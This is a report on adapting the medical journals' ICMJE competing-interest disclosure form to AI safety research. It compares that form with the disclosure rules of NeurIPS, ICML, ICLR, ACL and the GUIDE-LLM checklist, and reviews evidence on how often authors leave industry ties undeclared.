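# Declaring competing interests in AI safety research: adapting the medical journals' disclosure form

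## Competing interests and who pays for AI safety research

A competing interest, or conflict of interest, is a secondary interest, such as money or career, that may influence someone's judgment about a primary one, such as the validity of research. This distinction is standard in medical publishing, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets it out in its *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*. ICMJE member journals require every author to fill in a common disclosure form.

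AI safety research is the study of the risks, behaviour and safeguards of AI systems. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), employ some of its authors, fund others, and control many of the models that the rest want to study. Anyone adapting the medical journals' disclosure form to this field needs to find out whether its items capture the ties that AI safety authors have, and whether declaring a tie changes how readers judge the results.

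A competing interest arises from an author's situation, and an employment contract is enough to create one, whereas bias is a distortion in the work, such as choosing a test because the model will pass it or leaving out a bad run. An OpenAI researcher who measures how often OpenAI's model gives dangerous advice has a competing interest before any data exist, but may still report the rate accurately. A professor with no company ties can still bend results toward a pet theory. ICMJE grants that a relationship does not always mean a problematic influence on a paper, and it leaves that judgment to readers, who need the facts to make it. It also treats the appearance of a conflict as seriously as a real one, on the ground that both erode trust.

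Companies can influence research without anyone cheating. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied a field that depends on companies for its data much as AI safety research depends on developers for its models. They point out that a company can support scientists whose topics and methods tend to produce findings it likes. The literature as a whole can then favor the company even if each paper is honest.

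In AI safety research, it is often unclear which way a competing interest would bias a paper. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers have economic reasons not to look hard for, or publicise, findings that could hurt sales or attract regulation. But *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists reasons for developers to do safety work: a good safety reputation attracts staff and customers, the research can help with compliance, and some of it improves the product. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. So a paper reporting that a safeguard works is good for the developer's business, and a paper reporting that the developer's own model misbehaves might be too, if customers take the candour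 as a sign that the developer is careful. An editor who knows only that a tie exists can't tell which way the paper might be biased.

Delaney and colleagues also explain that companies leave some safety research unpublished because competitors or foreign governments could use it, and sometimes because nobody wants to write it up. A declaration is attached to a paper, so readers learn nothing from it about results a company didn't publish.

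Institutions can respond to a competing interest by disclosing it, managing it or prohibiting it. Disclosure, the purpose of the ICMJE form, leaves the interest in place but tells readers about it. Management also leaves it in place but limits what it can affect. ICMJE wants editors with a relevant relationship to withdraw from the decision on a manuscript, and suggests that for some sponsored studies editors may ask authors to sign a statement that they had full access to the data. Prohibition removes the arrangement. ICMJE comes closest to that when it tells authors to avoid agreements that let a sponsor interfere with their analysis or their freedom to publish. A conference could go much further and refuse all papers about a model from its developer's employees. Such a rule would seriously harm AI safety research, because those employees are often the only people who can examine the model's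 internals.

### What counts as a safety paper

A safety paper is any published report on the risks, behaviour or safeguards of AI systems. Some appear in journals or at conferences after peer review. Others are preprints, which authors post on a public server before or without review. Developers post research on their websites and also publish system cards, which report a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, usually when the model is released. Outside evaluators, organisations that test models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, also write reports.

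The duty to disclose usually comes from the publisher, so it depends on how the research is published. A journal editor can hold back an article until every author has completed the disclosure form. A developer writes and releases its own system card, so there is no editor to hold it back.

Journals are still the largest outlet for AI research as a whole. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey, counts about 124,000 journal publications in 2024, against roughly 62,000 at conferences and a similar number in preprint repositories. It is harder to tell where safety research is published. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, covers the three big machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). Its compilers warn that they did not count workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part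 of the field's work. Some topics barely appear at the conferences. Of the 2,328 safety papers they found, nine were on AI control, the study of how to limit the harm from a model that may be working against its developer.

Much of what is missing is on the developers' own sites. *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, another LessWrong count, covers both safety and other research, in 59 posts on OpenAI's blog and 86 on Anthropic's up to 2025, plus 233 papers in DeepMind's index since 2023. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of scholarly work, and had to collect them from the company's website. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, suspect that large companies are moving away from conferences in general. They cite the technical report on Meta's LLaMA model, which Meta released only as a preprint.

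Authors who publish outside journals can also declare competing interests if someone requires it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, follows the conflict-of-interest rules of RAND, a policy institute. Three of its authors disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and that several of the recommendations could "expand the market for services that Irregular provides". This tells many readers more than a job title alone would, because it connects the authors' employment to particular passages of the text.

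### The four main ties

Employment is the most obvious competing interest. For example, a Google DeepMind scientist who evaluates Gemini, Google's model, gets their salary and promotions from the company that sells it.

AI developers also fund researchers they do not employ. A university laboratory that pays a doctoral student from an Anthropic grant has a financial tie to Anthropic and an interest in having the grant renewed.

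Equity means shares, options or other rights whose value depends on the company's value. If an engineer leaves OpenAI for a nonprofit and keeps their shares, the byline on their papers will show an independent employer even though their savings still depend on OpenAI's value.

The last tie is access to models and computing. An evaluator who receives a model two weeks before its release, or an academic who runs experiments on free computing credits, gets no money but knows that the developer can decline to help next time. This tie is hard to avoid because companies own most of the models the field studies. According to Stanford HAI, industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025. Developers offered access to 45 of the 95 through an API, which lets outsiders send queries to a model without holding a copy, and did not release the training code for 80.

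Bak-Coleman and colleagues sort ties to companies into employment, funding and collaboration with company staff. Collaboration was the most common in their sample. In AI safety, a developer's employee who joins an outside project contributes working time, which is support in kind, much like computing credits. The same person can also have several ties, since an employee often holds equity and a grantee may also get early access.

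### How much of the research developers write and fund

Companies write a modest share of AI research as a whole. Stanford HAI attributes 11.5% of AI publications in 2024 to industry and 68.1% to academia. These figures cover only English-language work in OpenAlex and exclude publications with unknown affiliations. The excluded share may be large, since OpenAlex had no country for 39% of that year's AI publications.

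*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyse 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of empirical papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since, though the number of industry authors rose over the decade. The model identified affiliations correctly in about 96% of a hand-checked sample of 160 papers. The measure can overstate industry involvement, since a paper with one company co-author and ten academics counts as an industry paper. It also misses some company funding, because a professor on a company grant counts as purely academic.

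Gnewuch and Ruas used funding data, drawn mainly from acknowledgements, for 49,811 papers at ten top conferences, and found that companies had funded about 10% of those published from 2018 to 2022. The share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are a minimum, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder and a search for funders mostly misses help in the form of models or computing power. The database also lacked NeurIPS, the data end in 2022, and the study did not separate safety papers from the rest.

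Two counts of companies' share of safety research seem to differ widely. Strauss and colleagues found 1,178 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 383, about a third, came from companies. When they split each paper among institutions in proportion to its authors, the corporate share rose to 37%. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts 2,328 papers, of which 107 have authors from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. Together, these three companies have authors on at most 232 of the papers, or a tenth.

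Most of the gap probably comes from the denominators. Strauss and colleagues looked only at five companies (the three above plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities, so their third depends on which institutions they chose, and adding a seventh university would have lowered it. They also included research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, though not system cards, and defined safety broadly enough to include bias and privacy. The LessWrong analysis covers every accepted paper worldwide, but a language model classified each one from its title and abstract, and the compilers think they missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the tenth only to about 11%. Their total looks sound, because they put safety at 6.1% of papers at the three conferences in 2025, and *Whose Safety?* (2026), a separate count across ten venues, reports 6.4%.

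How safety is defined matters as much as the denominator. Delaney and colleagues included only technical work on preventing large-scale misuse and accidents, and only papers that appeared on a developer's website or had a first author at the developer. They found 80 such papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024.

For a conference chair, a tenth is a reasonable first estimate of the share of safety submissions with an author employed by a frontier developer. That figure understates the developers' share of what people read. In the data of Strauss and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. Foundation money matters too. The *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* dataset includes 120 papers that credit the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, more than the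 number with authors from any single developer.

These counts don't cover equity or access to models. They also rely on what authors print in the paper, and a study of social media research suggests how much that can miss. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. On 8% of the articles, at least one author was a company employee. Counting ties visible anywhere in the article, including funding notes and declarations, raised the share to 20%. It reached 49% when the researchers searched publication records and company award lists for authors' ties within each journal's own time limit of three to five years.

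That result doesn't justify multiplying the AI figures by six. The sample came from very prestigious journals, where the most prolific authors almost always had a tie, so results for a broad conference may differ. The search was also incomplete. For academic editors whose CVs were available, public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them.

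## What the medical form asks and what other journal rules add

By 2009 many medical journals asked authors about their financial ties, but each asked in its own way, so the same author could report different ties to different journals. In response, Drazen, Van Der Weyden and colleagues (2009) introduced one form for all ICMJE members in *Uniform format for disclosure of competing interests in ICMJE journals*, and put it in the public domain so that other journals could use it.

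### The versions of 2009, 2010 and 2013

Authors reported four types of information on the 2009 form. They listed their ties to companies that had supported the submitted work, for the whole life of that work, and to companies with an interest in the manuscript's general area, for the 36 months before submission. They also listed similar financial ties of their spouses and children under 18, and non-financial ties that might be relevant. According to The Scientist's *Med journals adopt disclosure rules*, the non-financial ties included political, personal, institutional and religious affiliations.

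The editors treated the first months as a trial and asked for comments. The comments on the questions about family members and non-financial ties were largely negative. ICMJE's *Toward More Uniform Conflict Disclosures* (2010) reports that people found it immensely difficult to define competing interests other than money paid by an interested party to an author or the author's institution. Some also doubted that it was ethical to ask about non-financial ties.

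So the editors replaced both questions with a single open one about any other relationship that readers might think had influenced the work. They still believed that indirect and non-financial factors could influence research, but they considered the open question less intrusive. They admitted that it "places the onus on the person completing the form". An author married to a drug company's director, for example, now had to decide for themselves whether to declare the marriage.

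The financial questions in ICMJE's 2010 form stayed detailed, with seven rows for support of the submitted work and 13 for other financial ties, including "Employment". The form had separate columns for money paid to the author and to the author's institution.

The next revision mostly made the form more convenient. *The New ICMJE Recommendations* (Rosenberg, Bauchner and colleagues, 2013) describes a form on which authors list each company or other body once and then state what kind of tie they have with it, which authors in pilot tests found easier. The form could also generate a disclosure statement for each author, which helped journals that print statements instead of linking to the forms. Rosenberg and colleagues present the time frame for the submitted work, from first planning to the present, as an improvement on a fixed number of years, although the 2009 form had already used the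 life of the work.

### The 2020 proposal and its critics

By 2020 the software behind the form no longer worked for a growing number of authors, but the editors were more worried that authors and readers misunderstood what a declaration meant. ICMJE's *A Disclosure Form for Work Submitted to Medical Journals*, an editorial from January 2020, describes authors who left out ties that others thought important, because they disagreed about what was relevant, misread a definition or forgot. Some authors also feared that readers would take anything listed as a "potential conflict of interest" for a sign of wrongdoing.

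The editors proposed three changes to the form. They would drop "Potential Conflicts of Interest" from the title to remove the stigma. Readers, rather than authors, would judge whether a tie was a conflict. Authors would fill in a checklist with a yes or no for every kind of tie, to make omissions less likely. The editors also agreed to accept declarations from online repositories, where an author keeps one list of ties and exports it in each journal's format.

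ICMJE's draft sorted ties into two categories. "Directly related" ties had supported the work itself, and "topically related" ties fell within the same broad field during the past 36 months. This division drew criticism from several sides.

In *Withholding conflicts of interest*, the bioethicist David Shaw (2020) objected that a company's money can influence an author whatever it was for. Shaw imagines a drug company that gives a researcher a large grant for the submitted diabetes study and also funds the researcher's work on transplants. The transplant money makes a biased judgment more likely, but the draft did not require the author to declare it because it neither supported the diabetes paper nor concerned diabetes. Marriage to the head of a drug company would also have fallen outside both categories.

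Experts from the Drug Commission of the German Medical Association made a similar point in a public comment to ICMJE (2020). They argued that people who receive something tend to want to give something back, and that the purpose of the payment makes little difference. In another of the 129 comments, an editor in Hong Kong warned that the two categories implied that authors could leave out anything that fitted neither, which would defeat the aim of letting readers decide (ICMJE, 2020).

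This criticism was sound, and ICMJE dropped the division from the final form. Authors now have to ask whether the paper could affect the company, regardless of the grant's topic. The transplant grant therefore counts if the company has a stake in the diabetes results.

The critics had less success with the title, which ICMJE kept neutral. Shaw complained that the words "conflicts of interest" did not appear in the draft. The German experts argued that the term describes an author's situation without accusing anyone, so avoiding it lost clarity for no benefit. They are right about the definition, but the editors were worried about how authors and readers would interpret the term. The choice probably matters little for a question about consulting fees, which an author can answer without knowing what a conflict is. It matters more for an open question about "other interests", where the author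 has only the general description as a guide.

Other bodies have kept the older wording. The European Association of Science Editors' *Declaration of competing interests* takes its list of ties from the ICMJE form but asks authors for interests "that might be perceived to influence your professional judgement". This lets authors make some of the judgments that ICMJE had tried to take away from them.

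Several commenters wanted more items. One told ICMJE that researchers receive gifts, even cars, and the final form mentions gifts. Karin Nyfort-Hansen, of the University of South Australia, asked ICMJE to name software in the item on equipment and materials, and to say whether authors should declare shares held through a pension or investment fund. The final form does neither. Joanne Khabsa, of the American University of Beirut, wanted items for employment, amounts of money, close relatives and planned ties, and none of these has an item today. Shaw had also criticised the draft for ignoring future conflicts and intellectual biases.

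One comment, however, warned that a long checklist could make disclosure less useful by burying important ties among trivial ones. It suggested putting the most serious ties first and gave shares in the company concerned as an example, but shares are item 11 of 13 in the final version.

### The 13 items

ICMJE offered the old and new forms side by side until June 30, 2021, and only the new one after that. The new form is still the current version, and its download page, ICMJE's *Disclosure of Interest* (2021), still carries the date February 2021. Teixeira da Silva and Daly (2023), in *Editors and Authors of Medical Journals Should Be Mindful of the New* ICMJE form, pointed out that journals were still using the old version. A conference chair who takes the form from a journal's website should therefore check which version it is.

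Authors have to declare everything "related" to the content of the manuscript. ICMJE defines this as any relation with for-profit or not-for-profit third parties whose interests the content may affect. The third party need not have paid for the paper. In ICMJE's example, someone writing about how common high blood pressure is should declare any ties to manufacturers of blood-pressure drugs, even if the manuscript names none of those drugs. Authors who are unsure whether to list something should list it.

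The table sets the current items beside the closest rows of the 2010 form.

| 2021 form | Closest part of the 2010 form |
|---|---|
| 1. All support for the manuscript, such as funding, study materials, medical writing and publication charges | Seven rows on the submitted work |
| 2. Grants or contracts from any entity | Grants, including pending ones |
| 3. Royalties or licences | Royalties |
| 4. Consulting fees | Consultancy |
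| 5. Payment for lectures, presentations, speakers' bureaus, manuscript writing or educational events | Three rows: lectures, manuscript preparation, educational presentations |
| 6. Payment for expert testimony | Expert testimony |
| 7. Support for attending meetings or travel | Travel, accommodation and meeting expenses |
| 8. Patents, whether planned, issued or pending | Patents |
| 9. Membership of a data safety monitoring board (a committee that watches a trial for harm) or an advisory board | Board membership |
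| 10. Leadership or fiduciary role in another board, society, committee or advocacy group, paid or unpaid | Board membership |
| 11. Stock or stock options | Stock or stock options |
| 12. Equipment, materials, drugs, medical writing, gifts or other services | A row on the submitted work only |
| 13. Other financial or non-financial interests | "Other", and the open question |
| No item | Employment |

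Item 1 has no time limit. If a company paid for a paper's first experiments six years ago, the author declares it. The other 12 items cover the past 36 months, so an author who last consulted for the company four years ago can leave that work out.

The form doesn't specify which date to count the 36 months from. The previous version was worse because it counted back from submission in its instructions and from publication in its table, and those dates can be a year apart. Anyone adapting the form could fix this by specifying which date to use.

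For each item, authors either name the bodies concerned or tick "None". They can add details in a comments column, such as whether the money went to them or to their institution. At the end, they certify that they have answered every question and have not changed the wording of any. So if the items don't fit a field, authors can't reword them, and the editor has to issue a different form.

### What the form leaves out

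ICMJE's general rules for medical publishing, the *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025), list employment first among financial relationships. Yet employment has gradually disappeared from ICMJE's disclosure form. It had its own row in 2010. By the time ICMJE (2020) proposed a new form in an editorial, the six-part form then in use mentioned employment only in a definition, as one of several sources of "Personal Fees". The 2021 form does not mention it at all, and ICMJE gave no reason in the 2020 editorial.

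The editors may have thought an item for employment unnecessary because articles normally print each author's affiliation. But an affiliation does not reveal a company the author left last year, and it may not reveal a second job. In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) also updated its Recommendations to tell authors not to list affiliations that did not contribute to the work, because listing them would mislead readers. Under this rule, a professor who spends one day a week at a drug company but writes a paper entirely on university time should not list the company as an affiliation, and the form has no item for the job. Readers will learn of it only if the professor thinks to report it under "other financial or non-financial interests" or counts the salary as a consulting fee.

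The phrase "third parties" causes another problem for people who study their own employer's products. On the older forms, authors had to answer "No" to the question about outside support if their employer had paid for the work. This was sensible for university employees, but it meant that a company scientist had no outside support to declare for a study paid for entirely by the company. The 2021 form asks for "all support", which seems to include an employer's money, but it still defines related ties as ties to third parties, so a company scientist could read it either way.

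The form also does not require authors to state amounts. Its predecessors told authors to report financial relationships "regardless of amount", so editors did not have to choose a threshold, but readers could not tell a small tie from a large one. A commenter on ICMJE (2020) objected that a $300 fee from a nonprofit is quite different from $300,000 in commercial consulting fees. On the current form, each would appear as one line, with no sum unless the author volunteered it.

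The older forms handled some indirect ties better. For grants outside the submitted work, authors had to declare only funders that the paper could affect financially. These expressly included foundations supported by bodies with a financial stake in the outcome. Authors could leave out government agencies and ordinary charities. The 2021 item is broader, covering grants from "any entity", but it omits the instruction to consider who funds a foundation. That instruction would be useful in AI safety, where some grant-makers' money is tied to developers.

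For a reader judging a particular result, the form's biggest omission is who controlled the study. Suppose a company pays for a trial of its blood-pressure drug and supplies the pills. The authors enter the company's name under item 1, with "funding and study drug" as a comment. The entry would be the same if the company had also chosen the comparison drug, kept the data on its own servers and reserved a right to stop publication. Item 1 records who supported the work but has no place for what the supporter did or was entitled to do.

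### Rules on funders, data and contracts

Medical journals address funders' control over research through the ICMJE Recommendations, which ask every article to state who supported the work and what part each supporter played in designing the study, collecting, analysing and interpreting the data, and writing the report. This role-of-funder statement must also mention any restrictions on submitting the report for publication. If the funder had no involvement and imposed no restrictions, the authors say so.

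For the blood-pressure trial, the authors might write that the company helped design the study, held the data and read the manuscript before submission, but could not delay or prevent publication. Readers could not have learned from the disclosure form that the company had a role in the design or that it had no power to suppress a bad result.

ICMJE also says that a funding statement should cover only direct support of the work, with a separate note if someone else paid for an author's time. Ties beyond the work belong in the disclosure.

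Articles should also state whether the authors had access to the study data, what kind of access it was, and whether it continues. Without the raw records, a scientist who received summary tables from a sponsor has to take the sponsor's word for how it produced them. Continuing access matters because someone may find a possible error after publication, and authors who have lost the data can't investigate it.

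ICMJE's *L. Clinical Trials* includes a separate section on authors' access to data, added in January 2026. All authors should be able to review the data behind the results. When academics work with people from outside academia, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. If a sponsor pays for the research, the contract should expressly give the authors access to the data. Editors may ask which authors had access and took part in the analysis.

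The section appears among the rules for clinical trials, so it is somewhat unclear how far it applies to other studies. However, it refers to "sponsored research" and collaborations without limiting either to trials, and ICMJE added a reference to it in the part of the Recommendations that covers competing interests in all kinds of article. An editor in another field could adopt it with hardly any changes.

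The 2025 edition of ICMJE's recommendations says that authors "should avoid entering into" agreements, before the research begins, that let a sponsor interfere with their access to all of the study's data or with its analysis or publication. The rule covers non-profit sponsors as well as companies. ICMJE adds that a policy dictating where authors may publish violates academic freedom, and that journals may require authors to show them the agreement in confidence. A journal can then compare the role-of-funder statement with the agreement.

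In January 2026, ICMJE strengthened its rule on agreements with study sponsors. The annotated edition of its Recommendations shows one word in this part replaced with "must" and no other rewording of the rule. ICMJE's list of the year's changes gives sponsor agreements and academic freedom as the subject of the revision here, so the sentence very probably now begins "Authors must avoid entering into agreements with study sponsors". Anyone quoting the rule in a policy should copy it from ICMJE's official edition.

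An author who had already signed a restrictive contract could treat "should" as advice that came too late. "Must" gives an editor firmer grounds for refusing the paper. It may also help authors negotiate with sponsors, because they can say that a restrictive clause will keep the study out of the leading medical journals.

Under the rule, a sponsor may still read a manuscript before publication. ICMJE's *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*, an editorial from 2001, accepts that a sponsor should have a defined period for review, for example 30 to 60 days, so that it can file for patents if necessary. The sponsor may not use that period to obstruct publication of the full results, including data that could hurt its product. An AI developer may want to see a safety paper early for other reasons, such as fixing a security flaw, but an editor can likewise allow a short delay without giving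 the developer a veto.

ICMJE treats deliberate failure to report a tie the form covers as misconduct, and its member journals can refuse a manuscript. Many other journals follow the Recommendations voluntarily, but ICMJE says it has no authority to monitor or enforce their compliance. In May 2025 ICMJE stopped keeping its list of journals that claimed to follow the Recommendations.

The form is therefore only part of the medical system, and some AI conferences have copied parts of it without the Recommendations. A conference that copied only the form would learn that a company had paid for a study, but it would have no rule requiring the authors to disclose that the company had kept the raw data or could have blocked the paper.

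## What AI conferences and journals ask, and how fully authors answer

Authors who publish AI safety research at machine-learning conferences face lighter disclosure rules than medical authors do, and the rules vary by conference. Of the three big conferences, NeurIPS asks the most detailed questions, which read like a shortened version of the ICMJE form.

### The NeurIPS funding statement

Once a paper is accepted, its authors answer two questions in the final version. In the first, NeurIPS (2026) asks them to list any third party that gave them money or other help for the work itself during the 36 months before submission. Help includes staff, data collection and labelling, evaluation, computing hardware, cloud computing and programming. The sample answer mentions a government grant, a company scholarship and donated GPUs, the chips used to train and run most AI models.

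The second question covers financial relationships outside the work over the same 36 months. Authors declare ties to any organisation that readers could see as influencing the paper, whatever the amount. Examples include a sabbatical at a company, a part-time job, lecture fees, a seat on a startup's advisory board and travel support. Authors also list revenue promised but not yet received, such as fees from a newly signed consulting contract.

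The NeurIPS policy suits AI research better than the medical form in two respects. The ICMJE form lists equipment and materials but not computing, on which many AI experiments depend. NeurIPS also specifies which date to count back from, which ICMJE leaves open. However, ICMJE sets no time limit on support for the paper itself, while NeurIPS applies the 36 months to both questions. This difference probably matters little at a conference, since few machine-learning projects take more than three years.

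The exemption for employers matters more. Authors can leave out an organisation they have listed as their primary affiliation, so a Google DeepMind scientist doesn't have to repeat what is already in the byline. The first question covers only third parties, which excludes employers. A team of OpenAI employees who tested OpenAI's model on OpenAI's computers could therefore truthfully answer "none" to both questions. Readers would still see the employer's name, but nothing would prompt the authors to mention their shares in the company.

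Neither question mentions shares. "Financial relationships" is broad enough to include them, but NeurIPS ends by asking for sources of revenue, and an author with unsold shares may have received no revenue from them. The examples also omit early access to an unreleased model. Both questions are about the authors' own money and support, so an author whose sister works at Anthropic has nothing to declare.

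Authors add the statement only after acceptance, according to NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement*, a separate guide with the same two questions. Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names. Acknowledgements could reveal who wrote the paper, so NeurIPS tells authors to leave them out at submission. Reviewers may therefore assess a paper on the safety of Google's Gemini without knowing that Google paid for it.

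NeurIPS also uses the term "conflict of interest" for ties between authors and reviewers. Everyone involved lists their employers, close relatives, doctoral advisers and recent co-authors in a profile on OpenReview, the website that handles the reviewing. The organisers use the last three years of each career history to avoid assigning papers to reviewers at the same institution. An author who has filled in this profile could easily think they have already declared their conflicts.

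The career history in an author's profile is public and should include even one-day-a-week consulting, so anyone can compare it with the statement in the paper. NeurIPS may reject a paper without review if an author's profile is out of date, but the rules for the funding statement don't mention any check or penalty.

### ICML, ICLR and the journals

Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, ICML asks authors to disclose financial and other substantive conflicts earlier, when they submit a paper. Its example is industry funding for work that "evaluates or promotes the funder's product", a description that fits much safety research. At first, only the program chairs, who run the conference, and the integrity chair see the disclosure. The program chairs may share limited details with others on the committee if they think a conflict matters for judging the paper. Accepted papers then carry a brief statement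 of relevant conflicts and financial support.

Disclosure before acceptance is better than disclosure afterward, because someone with power over the decision knows about the tie before making it. ICML's questions are weaker, because they don't list the kinds of ties to declare, set no look-back period, and leave authors to decide what others could reasonably see as an influence. Medical authors left out ties when they had to make that kind of judgment, which is why ICMJE moved to a checklist. ICML does say that it may reject submissions that break its peer-review rules.

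Anonymous review makes it hard to go further. ICML keeps acknowledgements and grant numbers out of submissions, for the same reason as NeurIPS. RAND did not have this problem with *AI Security Priorities*, the agenda whose authors included employees of a security company, and gave the peer reviewers the full disclosure statement before they started. It asked them whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could have favoured the conflicted parties, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. A conference chair could do part of this without revealing names, for example by telling reviewers that the maker of the tested model paid for the study.

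Disclosure at ICLR is mostly voluntary. The 2027 rules encourage authors to add an ethics statement if their paper raises ethical questions, and suggest conflicts of interest and sponsorship as possible topics. But ICLR requires a section on how authors used AI in their work, and provides sample wording for it. The conference therefore already has a precedent for compulsory disclosure, and the extra text doesn't count toward the page limit.

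The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on language technology. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) found no requirement in ACL's code of ethics for authors to declare conflicts of interest. They point out that the same researchers have to declare their conflicts when they publish in journals, and suggest that ACL add a short statement or checkbox to its submission form.

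Journals differ mainly in how many years of past interests authors must declare. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the period as three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. An author whose Meta grant ended four and a half years ago would have to declare it to *Science* but not to the other two.

| Venue | What authors declare | Look-back period | When they declare it |
|---|---|---|---|
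| NeurIPS 2026 | Third-party support for the work, including computing, and other financial relationships of any amount; primary affiliation exempt | 36 months before submission | After acceptance, in the paper |
| ICML 2026 | Financial and other substantive conflicts, and sources of financial support | None given | At submission, to the chairs; after acceptance, in the paper |
| ICLR 2027 | Conflicts and sponsorship, as suggested topics of an optional ethics statement | None given | In the paper, if the authors choose |
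| ACL conferences, early 2025 | No compulsory statement | None | Not applicable |
| *Nature*, *PNAS*, *Science* | Competing interests | 3, 4 and 5 years | In the published article |

### Item G.1 of the GUIDE-LLM checklist

The competing-interests question that best fits AI research comes from GUIDE-LLM, a behavioural science checklist for studies that use large language models as tools or examine the models themselves. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published the checklist in *Nature Human Behaviour* in June 2026, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. The last of its 14 items, G.1, covers competing interests. The others cover matters such as model versions, prompts and privacy.

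Authors answer G.1 with yes or no and describe any ties. The explanation in *GUIDE-LLM* asks about relationships with any organisation that has a financial interest in large language models, including technology companies that merely invest in AI. It gives these examples:

- research funding from such a company, or joint research with it, for this project or any other;
- free or subsidised computing, or access to models;
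- current and former professional affiliations;
- personal investments, such as shares;
- a relative who works for such a company.

Under G.1, authors must declare these ties whether or not they think the ties affected the research. The question covers much of what NeurIPS leaves out, and in one respect it is easier to answer than ICMJE's. Authors answering ICMJE's question have to work out whose interests the manuscript could affect, so someone with ties to Google who writes about Anthropic's Claude must decide whether the paper matters to Google. Under G.1, they would declare those ties simply because Google sells language models.

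G.1 is loosely worded in places. Funding for other projects counts if it came "within the past years", with no number given, and former affiliations have no time limit. G.1 also doesn't specify whether an author should declare a pension fund that holds Microsoft shares. Like the ICMJE form, it has no question about what a company was entitled to do, such as read the paper before publication.

The checklist was developed through a Delphi study, a method in which experts vote in several rounds on a list of proposals. A core team of ten drafted 29 items. In the first round, 68 experts rated each item from −2 (strongly exclude) to +2 (strongly include), and the competing-interests item averaged 1.0. The team then merged and reworded items until 22 remained. In the second round, 80 experts voted to include or exclude each one, and an item needed more than two-thirds of the votes to stay on the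 list.

G.1 got 58 of 80 votes (72.5%), the lowest share of the 14 items that passed, and would have failed if five of those 58 experts had voted against it. The reason for the lower support is unclear. Some experts told the organisers informally that they had voted against useful items because the items suited only certain studies or because other procedures covered them. The second reason may explain some of the votes against G.1, since journals already ask about competing interests.

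The paper's authors all sat on the expert panel that voted, and 19 of them declare ties, nearly all to technology companies. These range from research grants to part-time jobs at Google and Apple. The others "declare no competing interests", though two of them list Microsoft Research in the byline. At NeurIPS, they could have left that employer out of their declaration. But G.1 asks for current affiliations with companies that sell AI, so even the people who wrote the question seem to have followed different conventions about where to answer it.

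*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose money. On their checklist, Marks and Vollberg answered "Yes" to G.1, although neither of the ties they describe is to an AI developer. Marks works for NatWest, a bank, and did the research in a personal capacity. A Swiss public grant supports Vollberg and paid about $70 for API access. They state that AI companies provided no funding, computing, model access or other support.

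In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people practised comforting a chatbot, some of them with feedback from an AI coach. Both the chatbot and the coach ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The authors ticked "No" and wrote that they declare no competing interests. That may be accurate, but they didn't say who paid for the model, whereas Marks and Vollberg did. An editor who adopts G.1 should ask for a sentence of explanation whether the answer is "Yes" or "No".

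*How to use GUIDE-LLM* tells authors to put the completed checklist in the supplementary material, where reviewers can see it. A double-blind conference would need to withhold the answer to G.1 until acceptance or send it only to the chairs, because an answer like Marks and Vollberg's identifies the authors.

### How many ties authors leave out

The best evidence on undeclared ties to technology companies comes from Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who studied 295 social media research articles by 1,210 authors. They searched OpenAlex and used overlaps between reference lists to identify the core of the field.

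An article had a "disclosable tie" if at least one author had worked for, received funding from or collaborated with staff of Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the journal's look-back period. The researchers confirmed every funding and employment tie by hand, using sources other than OpenAlex. They counted a Google grant even if the article was about Facebook, because research on a competitor's product, or on social media in general, can affect all the companies.

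About half of the articles (49%, 95% credible interval 43% to 55%) had a disclosable tie, but only 20% showed one anywhere in the article, and 13% explicitly declared a competing interest. About six in ten of the articles with ties therefore gave no sign of them.

Most articles carried a declaration, usually that there was nothing to declare. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, about 95 (42%) had a disclosable tie. Such a declaration was therefore weak evidence that the authors had no recent link to the four companies.

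We can't conclude that 42% of these declarations were false, because the most common tie was collaboration, and a professor who once wrote a paper with a Meta employee may not think of that as a competing interest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that the mix of employment, funding and collaboration was similar whether or not the article revealed a tie, which counts against the idea that authors simply treat collaboration as exempt. But an article could reveal a tie through a company co-author's byline without anyone having declared anything, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter.

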